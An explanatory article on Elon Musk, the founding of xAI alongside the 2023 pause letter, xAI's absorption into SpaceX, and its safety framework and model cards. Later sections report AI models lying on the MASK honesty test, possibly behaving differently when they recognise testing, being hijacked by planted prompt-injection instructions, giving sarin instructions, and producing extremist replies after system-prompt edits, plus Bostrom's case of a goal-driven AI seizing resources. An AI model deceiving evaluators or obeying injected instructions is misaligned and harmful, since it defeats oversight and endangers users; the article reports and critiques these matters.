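Nine days later Musk sent a much harsher message. He said that unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

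OpenAI cites this email as evidence that Musk knew it would need investors. He didn't say where the billions should come from, but he can hardly have expected donations. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk predicts that donors will "run to the hills" when they see a figure of $10 billion. By December 2018, Zilis had told him twice that Altman planned to sell investors a capped share of the profits.

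## Why did Musk start xAI in the month he called for a pause?

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The FLI letter he signed, which called for laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, is dated 13 days later. He says he wanted a pause but never expected one, which is plausible. But he was already building a laboratory when he signed, and the pause would have hardly affected it.

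### Complaints from outside, 2019 to early 2023

Before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it sent Musk the announcement. By OpenAI's account, his only feedback was to ask it to be explicit that he had "no financial interest" in the new company. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times over the years and he declined.

In February 2020 Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open". He added that he had very limited insight into the organisation and did not have high confidence in Dario Amodei on safety. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had reviewed applications for Musk's safety grants five years earlier. In September 2020, after Microsoft got its exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

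By October 2022 Musk was complaining to Altman privately. Altman asked Shivon Zilis how to respond, then wrote back that he agreed the situation "feels bad" and that Musk could still have shares. Musk, who was about to take over Twitter, suggested they talk that week.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Musk bought Twitter. Musk called it "scary good" and said that dangerously strong AI was not far off. He also announced that he had stopped OpenAI from training on Twitter's data until he understood more about its governance and revenue plans. On the day xAI launched, Fortune (2023) cited an earlier, more measured remark by Musk that Microsoft might be more in control than OpenAI's leaders realised.

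Musk was therefore unhappy with OpenAI well before ChatGPT made it valuable. In 2015 he had feared that Google alone would control AGI, and he now feared the same of Microsoft. He responded as he had then, by starting a new laboratory.

### March to July 2023

Musk began recruiting before he incorporated X.AI. On 27 February The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had approached researchers about building a rival to ChatGPT, including Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind. The filing of 9 March named Musk as sole director of X.AI and authorised 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The secretary was Jared Birchall, who in 2017 had registered a company for Musk that was meant for OpenAI but never used. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five days after the filing.

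FLI dated its letter 22 March, and the press covered it on 29 March. OpenAI says Musk signed on the 22nd, but that is the date on the letter, and he may have signed on another day. Either way, xAI already existed. The Verge wrongly reported in its live coverage of the 2026 trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, that he signed shortly before he incorporated the company. FLI's list of signatories described him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.

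News of the company came out in April. Business Insider reported that Musk had bought 10,000 GPUs for one of Twitter's data centres. According to Silicon Republic, Business Insider's source took this as a sign that he was "committed", since Twitter had little other reason to spend so much. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported that the Nevada filing surfaced on 14 April, which was more than three weeks after the date on the letter. The Financial Times reported that he was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX for money.

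In an interview broadcast on Fox News on 17 April, Musk told Tucker Carlson he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that seeks the truth and tries to understand the universe. He accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct. He admitted he was starting late, but said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership.

xAI opened its website on 12 July and gave its goal as to "understand the true nature of the universe". It listed 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. The best known was probably Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, a co-author of the 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, described it as the most-cited paper in AI.

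Two days later Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Kyle Kosic, a new xAI employee who had come from OpenAI, gave a reason that OpenAI's founders would have recognised. He thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", according to McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

### Would the pause have applied to xAI?

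*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, beginning immediately. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. FLI also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. It said it wasn't asking for a pause on AI development in general.

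As Fortune (2023) pointed out, FLI didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. FLI also didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the limit could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. The FAQs also said that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and didn't affect systems already on the market.

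The letter was a request with no legal force. It called on "all AI labs", which included a new one like xAI. But a company without a model could comply and still raise money, hire researchers, buy chips and train models up to the level of GPT-4. xAI had to do all of that before it could train anything more powerful.

xAI's first model shows how little the pause would have required of it. The company announced Grok in early November 2023, after the six months would have ended. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, xAI gave Grok's score as 73%, against 86% for GPT-4. xAI could probably have obeyed the letter in full without changing any of its plans for that year.

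OpenAI goes further and wrongly calls the letter "a call for only OpenAI to stop development", arguing that nobody else then had a system at GPT-4's level. The limit applied to what a laboratory trained next, regardless of what it already had, so Google and Anthropic would also have had to hold back any larger system. OpenAI might not have lost much at first, since Altman said that April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

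Still, a pause of this kind helps whoever is behind. If xAI was two years behind the leaders and they stood still for six months while it kept working, the gap would shrink to 18 months. FLI, answering a question about rival countries, said six months was too short for others to catch up, which may be right, but a late starter gains even if it only gets closer.

### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

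In court in 2026, Musk argued that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, Axios reported. The same day, according to Bloomberg, he told OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt that being a for-profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. So if xAI was going to be safer than OpenAI, it had to be because of the AI it built.

Musk explained his theory on the evening of the launch, in a Twitter discussion with two members of Congress covered in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. He wanted to make an AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He reasoned that such a system would try to understand the universe and would want people to continue, since "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". In the Fox interview, he had compared this to how people treat chimpanzees. We could wipe them out,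 but we are glad they exist and try to protect them.

Musk thought this was better than programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because of an "inversion problem", in which the morality could be flipped into its opposite. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported a similar failure, in which a coding error reversed the reward they were using to train a language model. They had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. But an error of this kind can reverse any reward, including one for curiosity or truth.

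Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had an objection to the theory long before Musk proposed it. In *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended in 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to acquire resources. His example was an AI whose only goal is to find out whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true. It might convert the whole solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone and using the atoms in their bodies.

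Musk compared a universe with people to one without them, but a powerful AI would have many more options. It could take the land and energy that people need and use them for telescopes, particle accelerators or some new form of life that it found more interesting. It could also satisfy its curiosity about people by keeping a few or experimenting on them. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, made this point shortly after the launch when he wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this rarely ends well for the flies.

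A defender of the theory could reply that a curious AI would leave us alone because a free civilisation is more interesting than captive people. This might be true if the AI found the same things interesting as we do, but giving it that human taste is about as hard as giving it human values. A curious AI could also still lie to the people running it.

Musk's choice between curiosity and programmed morality also left out an approach that his own 2015 gift had paid for. Stuart Russell's group designed a method in which a robot learns what a person wants, so nobody has to write down a moral code in advance. This method makes people's wishes the aim, whereas under Musk's theory people survive only as a side effect of being interesting. Russell's method doesn't fully settle whose wishes should count when people disagree.

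Musk told members of Congress that a good outcome from AI was more likely than a bad one, and that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive within five or six years.

xAI did have an adviser who took such dangers seriously. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about existential risk from AI. FLI had cited one of his papers in the pause letter. That spring his organisation published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed it. Hendrycks took a symbolic salary of one dollar from xAI and no shares, which limited his financial interest in the company. But an adviser can only recommend, and xAI's launch announcement gave him no stated power to delay or block a model.

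### Did Musk want a pause, or a slower OpenAI?

Reid Hoffman, who had helped fund OpenAI and had since co-founded another AI company, Inflection, was suspicious straight away. He told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance at signing a six month pause" while trying to speed up one's own effort. Musk had a motive, since the pause would have held back the companies he was trying to catch, and he signed without mentioning that he had just founded a competitor. When Savitt asked him at the trial why he hadn't disclosed it, Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people. That doesn't explain the omission, because readers who knew about the company could have judged his signature differently whether or not the letter was binding. The February report about his recruiting makes the omission less serious, but only for people who had seen it.

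There is less evidence that Musk's purpose was to slow OpenAI. He didn't write the letter. FLI says its staff wrote it in consultation with experts including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, and that the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Musk had also been giving similar warnings since 2014, when he had no laboratory of his own. OpenAI would have had good reason to publish any document showing that he meant the letter to slow it down, but its published timeline relies on the dates instead.

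A change of mind doesn't explain much either, because Musk was recruiting before he signed the letter and, after the launch, still said he favoured a pause. His position on regulation is less clear. By signing the letter, he asked AI developers to work with policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" the development of AI governance, and in June he repeated his call for strong regulation. In July, as the head of an AI company, he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before starting oversight, which could take up half the time he forecast was left before superhuman AI.

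Around the time the letter was released, Musk tweeted that the leading AGI developers would not heed the warning, "but at least it was said". At a conference in Paris on 16 June 2023, he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). On 12 July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

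Musk said under oath in a deposition that he had signed the letter calling for a pause because "it seemed like a good idea" and he wanted "to urge caution with AI development." TechCrunch quoted the exchange in *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*, and Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* dates the deposition to September 2025.

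Musk predicted in the tweet that the letter would fail to stop anyone. His other statements came after it had failed, when it was easy to say he had expected that. He wasn't alone in expecting it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem in March. Each laboratory might prefer that everyone stop, but a laboratory that stops alone falls behind. FLI suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause and kept going because of competitive pressure. Jaan Tallinn, who also signed, likewise treated the letter partly as a public statement. He said six months later, in Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded.

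Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended Musk on the same grounds. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he said Musk obviously wanted a pause, but as long as there wasn't one, "he feels he has to also stay in the game". Tegmark knew Musk well but was hardly neutral, since Musk was an adviser to FLI and had donated to it.

Musk's account is the most convincing of these explanations, partly because he had reasoned the same way before. In 2015 he accepted Altman's argument that if nobody could stop AGI, someone other than Google should build it. But Musk wasn't competing to build AGI in early 2023. By choosing to enter, he gave the existing laboratories one more rival and gave advocates of any future pause one more company to persuade. When his lawyer told the judge in his lawsuit that AI could kill everyone, she replied that it was "ironic" that Musk was "creating a company that's in the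 exact same space", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026).

He could also have shown that he was serious about the pause by announcing xAI when he signed and promising that it would stop at GPT-4's level if the other laboratories did. He would have given up nothing if they refused, and very little if they agreed, because xAI was so far behind. He did not say in any of these explanations that he had offered such a promise.

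## Who owns xAI now, and how is it tied to other AI companies?

SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk controls SpaceX. xAI is now part of a listed company, and it rents much of its computing power to Anthropic, one of its main rivals.

### From start-up to part of SpaceX

xAI needed outside money early. Soon after releasing Grok in late 2023, it disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, The Decoder reported. It went on to raise $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. Tesla put $2 billion into the last of these rounds, so Tesla's shareholders paid for part of a laboratory that belonged mainly to Tesla's chief executive and other investors.

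Musk also merged xAI with two of his other companies. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, the former Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, valuing the laboratory at $250 billion and paying its owners in SpaceX shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes both mergers as deals "between entities under common control". Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time, so no independent buyer agreed to either price.

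SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. It planned to raise $74.4 billion after costs by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each, and to spend part of the money on AI data centres. xAI became SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

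### How much of it does Musk control?

A Class A share in SpaceX carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Musk owns nearly 92% of the Class B shares. SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.4% of all votes after the listing. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes before the listing at 85.1%. He owns much less of the company itself, about 46% based on the share counts in the prospectus, or about 40% without 1.3 billion shares that he can vote but has not yet earned.

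Some of those unearned shares give Musk a large personal incentive to build computing capacity for AI, whatever he thinks about its dangers. He earns 302 million of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. At the listing price, those 302 million shares would be worth about $41 billion. The other billion shares depend on market values and a permanent Mars colony with at least a million people.

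Musk can choose most of SpaceX's directors with his Class B shares alone, and the rest as long as he has a majority of all the votes. Stock exchange rules let a company with a controlling shareholder operate without a mostly independent board, and SpaceX said it intended to use such exemptions. Its audit committee must still be independent.

When Musk sought control of OpenAI's planned company in 2017, he said that his control would change quickly. At SpaceX, the special voting rights of Class B shares last as long as any of those shares exist. When other holders sell their Class B shares, the shares generally convert to Class A shares, which have a tenth of the votes, so Musk's share of the vote can rise without his buying anything.

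### The lost public benefit status

The Decoder explained that xAI, as a Nevada public benefit corporation, had to publish a yearly report and have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed CNBC's findings from state records. Three months earlier, Musk had filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public purpose. The change in xAI's status drew so little notice that Fortune (2025) still called it a public benefit corporation a year later. Musk's amended complaint against OpenAI, also from 2025, still cited the yearly report.

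The status had never limited xAI's profits, so losing it probably changed little in the company's daily work. But the loss ended a yearly outside check on xAI, whose founder had asked for independent audits of AI laboratories 14 months earlier.

OpenAI, by contrast, promised in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, after former employees and charities had petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. That October, OpenAI restructured the business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and owns about a quarter of it.

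| | OpenAI after October 2025 | xAI inside SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Part of an ordinary Texas corporation |
| Who chooses the directors | A nonprofit | Musk, through his votes |
| Who can profit | Investors, staff and the nonprofit | SpaceX's shareholders |

By the standard Musk applied to OpenAI in court, that seeking a profit makes a laboratory unsafe, xAI is worse than OpenAI because no charity controls it. But a company with ordinary shareholders can still be careful, and nonprofit control is only as good as the people on the nonprofit's board. xAI was also never funded by charitable donations, so it broke no promise to donors when it changed its legal form.

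### What SpaceX tells investors about AI

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as one AI business, which had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Another part of SpaceX made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, mostly from its satellite internet service, Starlink. SpaceX as a whole lost $2.6 billion that year, but would have made about $3.8 billion without the AI business.

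AI accounted for 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 76%, or $7.7 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* put the company's debt at $29.1 billion at the end of that quarter. So SpaceX could cover xAI's billions in losses, which few independent start-ups could have done, but it was borrowing heavily.

The results improved sharply once SpaceX began renting out computers on a large scale.

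| Period | Revenue of the AI business | Operating result of all of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $2.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | Loss of $1.9 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | Profit of $2.8 billion |

The figures from April onwards come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The AI business overtook Starlink in the third quarter. Gerut reported that analysts still expect SpaceX's capital spending to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028.

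In the prospectus, SpaceX also warns at length about the risks of AI, including deepfakes, bias, "AI deception" and chatbots that flatter their users. It says that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a heightened risk of explicit or exploitative content. It discloses investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI to make sexual images of others without consent, and images of children in sexualised contexts. It also says it has already lost access to some markets.

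These warnings are mostly about fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. That is normal for a prospectus, which tells investors how they might lose money. In March 2023 Musk signed a letter asking for much faster progress on AI governance, but in 2026 his company listed the European Union's AI Act and new AI laws in California and New York among the rules that could raise its costs or delay its products. This shows that Musk would now pay part of the cost of regulation. It doesn't prove that he has turned against it, because a company can support a law and still warn investors what it will cost.

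SpaceX cites existential threats as a reason to settle other planets and says AI will speed up that mission. In 2012, Hassabis had told Musk to count AI among such threats.

### Where Grok stands

SpaceXAI is behind the leaders. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

SpaceXAI has tried to catch up with the help of Cursor, a company that makes a popular AI tool for programmers. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power in return for joint work on models and an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX didn't buy Cursor, it would owe it $10 billion in fees. SpaceX has since bought the company. It expected Cursor's data to improve Grok. Programmers' work is valuable for training because a computer can often check whether code runs.

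SpaceXAI and Cursor meant their first joint model to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). That was in July, and both rivals have released stronger models since. SpaceXAI followed with Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described Grok 4.7 as better at long tasks. Grok 5, which SpaceX was already training in May, was not among these releases.

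Although Grok is built into X, only about 117 million of the roughly 550 million people or accounts that used X or Grok each month in early 2026 used Grok's AI features.

The laboratory's clearest strength is building data centres. SpaceX says xAI got the first part of Colossus, its original supercomputer, running inside an old factory in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus 2 running in 91 days. A new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years. xAI therefore had a large supply of chips when a more popular laboratory was running short.

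### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

That laboratory was Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reviewed applications for Musk's safety grants in 2015. Amodei said on 6 May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceX would give Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. xAI would keep working on Colossus 2.

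The deal grew within two weeks. On 20 May, Anthropic's Tom Brown announced in a post, quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, that the company would also use part of Colossus 2. By June the total was about 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. It keeps the rights to its models and data.

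Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over three years, but neither company is bound for that long. The 20 May version of the prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), let either side leave with 90 days' notice. The June version added that this right began only after the first three months, so the earliest possible exit was about six months after the start, by which time Anthropic would have owed less than $7.5 billion. Those three months have passed, so either company can now end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

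At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. That would be about half of the AI business's third-quarter revenue and more than SpaceX's entire operating profit. Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to counter, also rents computing power from SpaceX, according to Gerut.

### What it means to earn money from a rival

Musk doubted Amodei on safety in 2020, but by May 2026 Axios described him as having grown to love Anthropic. But two months later, he still said that its founders had helped speed up the AI race by breaking with OpenAI.

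The deal can be defended on safety grounds. Anthropic is well known for its AI safety research, and if somebody is going to use those chips, Musk could reasonably prefer Anthropic to a more careless company. But SpaceX also had expensive computing capacity to fill and a share sale a month away, and Anthropic is the strongest competitor of OpenAI, which both Musk and xAI were suing. All of these were reasons to make the deal, so it is hard to tell which mattered most to him.

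In 2023 a pause would have helped xAI because it was behind. It is still behind, but SpaceX now earns money whenever xAI's rivals need more computing power. A pause on training larger models could reduce that need, though SpaceX wouldn't lose all the income, because Anthropic would still have to run its existing models for customers. Musk therefore now has a financial reason to want the leading laboratories to keep growing.

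At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $41 million a day, more than the $38 million Musk gave OpenAI over four years. The money belongs to SpaceX, not to Musk personally, and whatever is left after SpaceX pays for electricity and chips can go towards Grok. A fee of this size would have covered almost half of SpaceX's capital spending on AI in the first quarter of 2026. Customers who choose Claude because they think Anthropic is careful are therefore helping to fund a competing laboratory, whether or not it is careful too.

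The agreement is also risky for Anthropic. SpaceX told investors that the agreement lets it take the capacity back for its own projects if it needs to. If Grok 5 or a later model became popular enough to need those 325,000 GPUs, Musk could reclaim them with three months' notice, and Anthropic would have to find replacements in a market where it had already struggled to buy enough.

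## Has xAI followed the safety practices Musk called for?

xAI has adopted some of them, mostly late and in a weaker form than Musk had asked of other laboratories. It has a written safety framework, and it now publishes test results when it releases a major model. But it put Grok 4 on sale in July 2025 with no safety report, and a few weeks later it broke one of the two numerical limits it had set for itself. Grok's worst public failures were of kinds that those limits didn't cover.

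### What Musk had asked for

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, backing independent audits, dedicated regulators and liability for harm. He also endorsed its principle that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they were confident the risks were manageable. That September, after a closed meeting with US senators, he told reporters that AI needed a referee.

He never presented these requests as promises about xAI in particular, but they applied to xAI as much as to any other laboratory.

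### The safety framework and its deadlines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would name the levels of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below those levels, it would not develop or deploy it.

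xAI (2025) met the deadline with a draft dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it didn't cover Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. xAI promised an updated version within three months. In March METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, still listed xAI's policy as a draft in its comparison of 12 companies. The final version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, came more than three months after xAI's own deadline.

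xAI has since replaced it twice.

| Version | Risks covered | Numerical limits for release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use and loss of control, in future models only | Examples |
| August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted questions; lies in under 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
| December 2025 | The same, including catastrophic risk as California law defines it | The same two |
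| June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None published |

The first limit concerns weapons. In the December version, xAI (2025) said it had worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio to write harmless and dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and that it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous ones.

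The second limit was meant to address loss of control. A MASK test might have the model play a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo while a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally. If the model says no to the tester but said yes to the tourist, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, helped devise the test.

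*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, objected that the MASK test has little to do with losing control of an AI. A model with hidden goals would have good reason to behave honestly during testing, and MASK mainly measures whether a model follows instructions to mislead. Even if the test is accepted, a 50% limit on lying is lenient, because answers that dodge the question don't count as lies. Grok 2 had lied in 63% of cases and been honest in only 14%.

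The point about hidden goals applies to behavioural tests at every laboratory, and xAI conceded in December that a system may act differently when it recognises a test. The 50% limit, which is specific to xAI, would allow a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time, and it is hard to see why a company worried about deception would accept that.

In the current version, xAI (2026) describes a fuller process. It promises a complete risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones after events such as a model update or a serious incident. It estimates how likely and severe each harm is, allows a safety margin, and releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, xAI may limit the model to trusted users, remove features for some customers or repeat the assessment. In an emergency it may block accounts or temporarily shut a system down.

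xAI takes cyberattacks more seriously than before. In December it relied on Grok simply refusing to help with them, because outside tests had found its models weaker than a human professional. Six months later it wrote that the most advanced models could already give attackers meaningful help.

But xAI itself decides what is acceptable, which falls far short of the independent audits Musk had asked for. It mentions "risk tiers" without publishing them, so outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed one. It also still describes the escape of a superintelligent AI as "speculation", although Musk has publicly warned about such AI since 2014.

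### Safety reports, before and after release

AI companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release a major model. xAI published its first in August 2025, so Grok 1, 2 and 3 were released without one.

| Model | Released | Date of safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
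| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

The six-week gap for Grok 4 drew the most criticism. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Both companies stood to gain from a rival's embarrassment, and OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card. But anyone could check that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that other laboratories had delayed their reports while xAI seemed to have skipped its report entirely. xAI replied that it had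 tested Grok 4 internally, but gave no details.

xAI's delayed *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score 22%. It also acknowledges that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to "facilitate serious criminal activity", but says that with new safeguards Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests. The LessWrong critique disputes how well those safeguards worked. It reports that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards in July, and that about a week after the model card was published, it still complied with a request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. Grok refused when asked again later.

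According to the critique, xAI originally wrote in the report that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Grok 4's hacking ability. A day or two later, xAI deleted the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that outside testing had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional. The deletion may have an innocent explanation, but readers of the revised report could not tell whom to ask about the testing.

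xAI broke its own limit within a week of publishing it. On MASK, where the limit was 50%, Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, lied in 71.9% of cases, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI released it anyway. It argued that the result was not a serious concern, because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, and because the model knew less about weapons and hacking than Grok 4.

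The limit had no exception for coding models, and a model that writes and runs code can do damage that a chatbot can't. In tests, hidden instructions planted by an attacker hijacked the coding model 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI still described the model as robust to such attacks.

For the next model, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) again described safety tests done before release. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The 63% rate is also above the limit, and customers could turn reasoning off.

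Later reports came out on time or close to it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) both describe their models as already public, so neither report preceded its release. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, covered the Grok 4.5 release on 9 July, the same month as SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, reported the next release on the date of its safety report and thought the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation.

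SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is much more thorough than the early reports. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in two of the company's test sets. It helped with 6.9% of risky hacking requests, compared with 22.8% to 35.7% for rival models, but SpaceXAI wrote that test itself. Some results were worse than Grok 4.5's. On a public set of attempts to get round its safeguards, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5%.

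SpaceXAI reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% for Grok 4.6. The company now leaves out answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, such as the zoo assistant. That is a fair correction to a test its critics had mocked, but the new rate can't be compared with the earlier figures, so we can't tell from them how much more honest Grok has become.

The company also reports that Grok 4.6 stayed below the framework's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the public framework gives no figures for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, so any threshold for that test must be higher than that, or more than three times a human expert's score.

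### When Grok failed in public

On 14 May 2025 Grok, which answers people who tag it on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The term refers to the false claim that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has promoted similar claims.

xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had caused the replies. Early that morning, someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and monitor Grok around the clock. Three months earlier it had blamed another employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald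 Trump of spreading misinformation. So for the second time that year, one person had been able to change what Grok told the public about politics.

xAI did publish the prompts, but its other precautions failed to prevent a worse incident eight weeks later. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI apologised four days later for "horrific behavior". It said an update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The instructions in the update told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI said the underlying model was not to blame.

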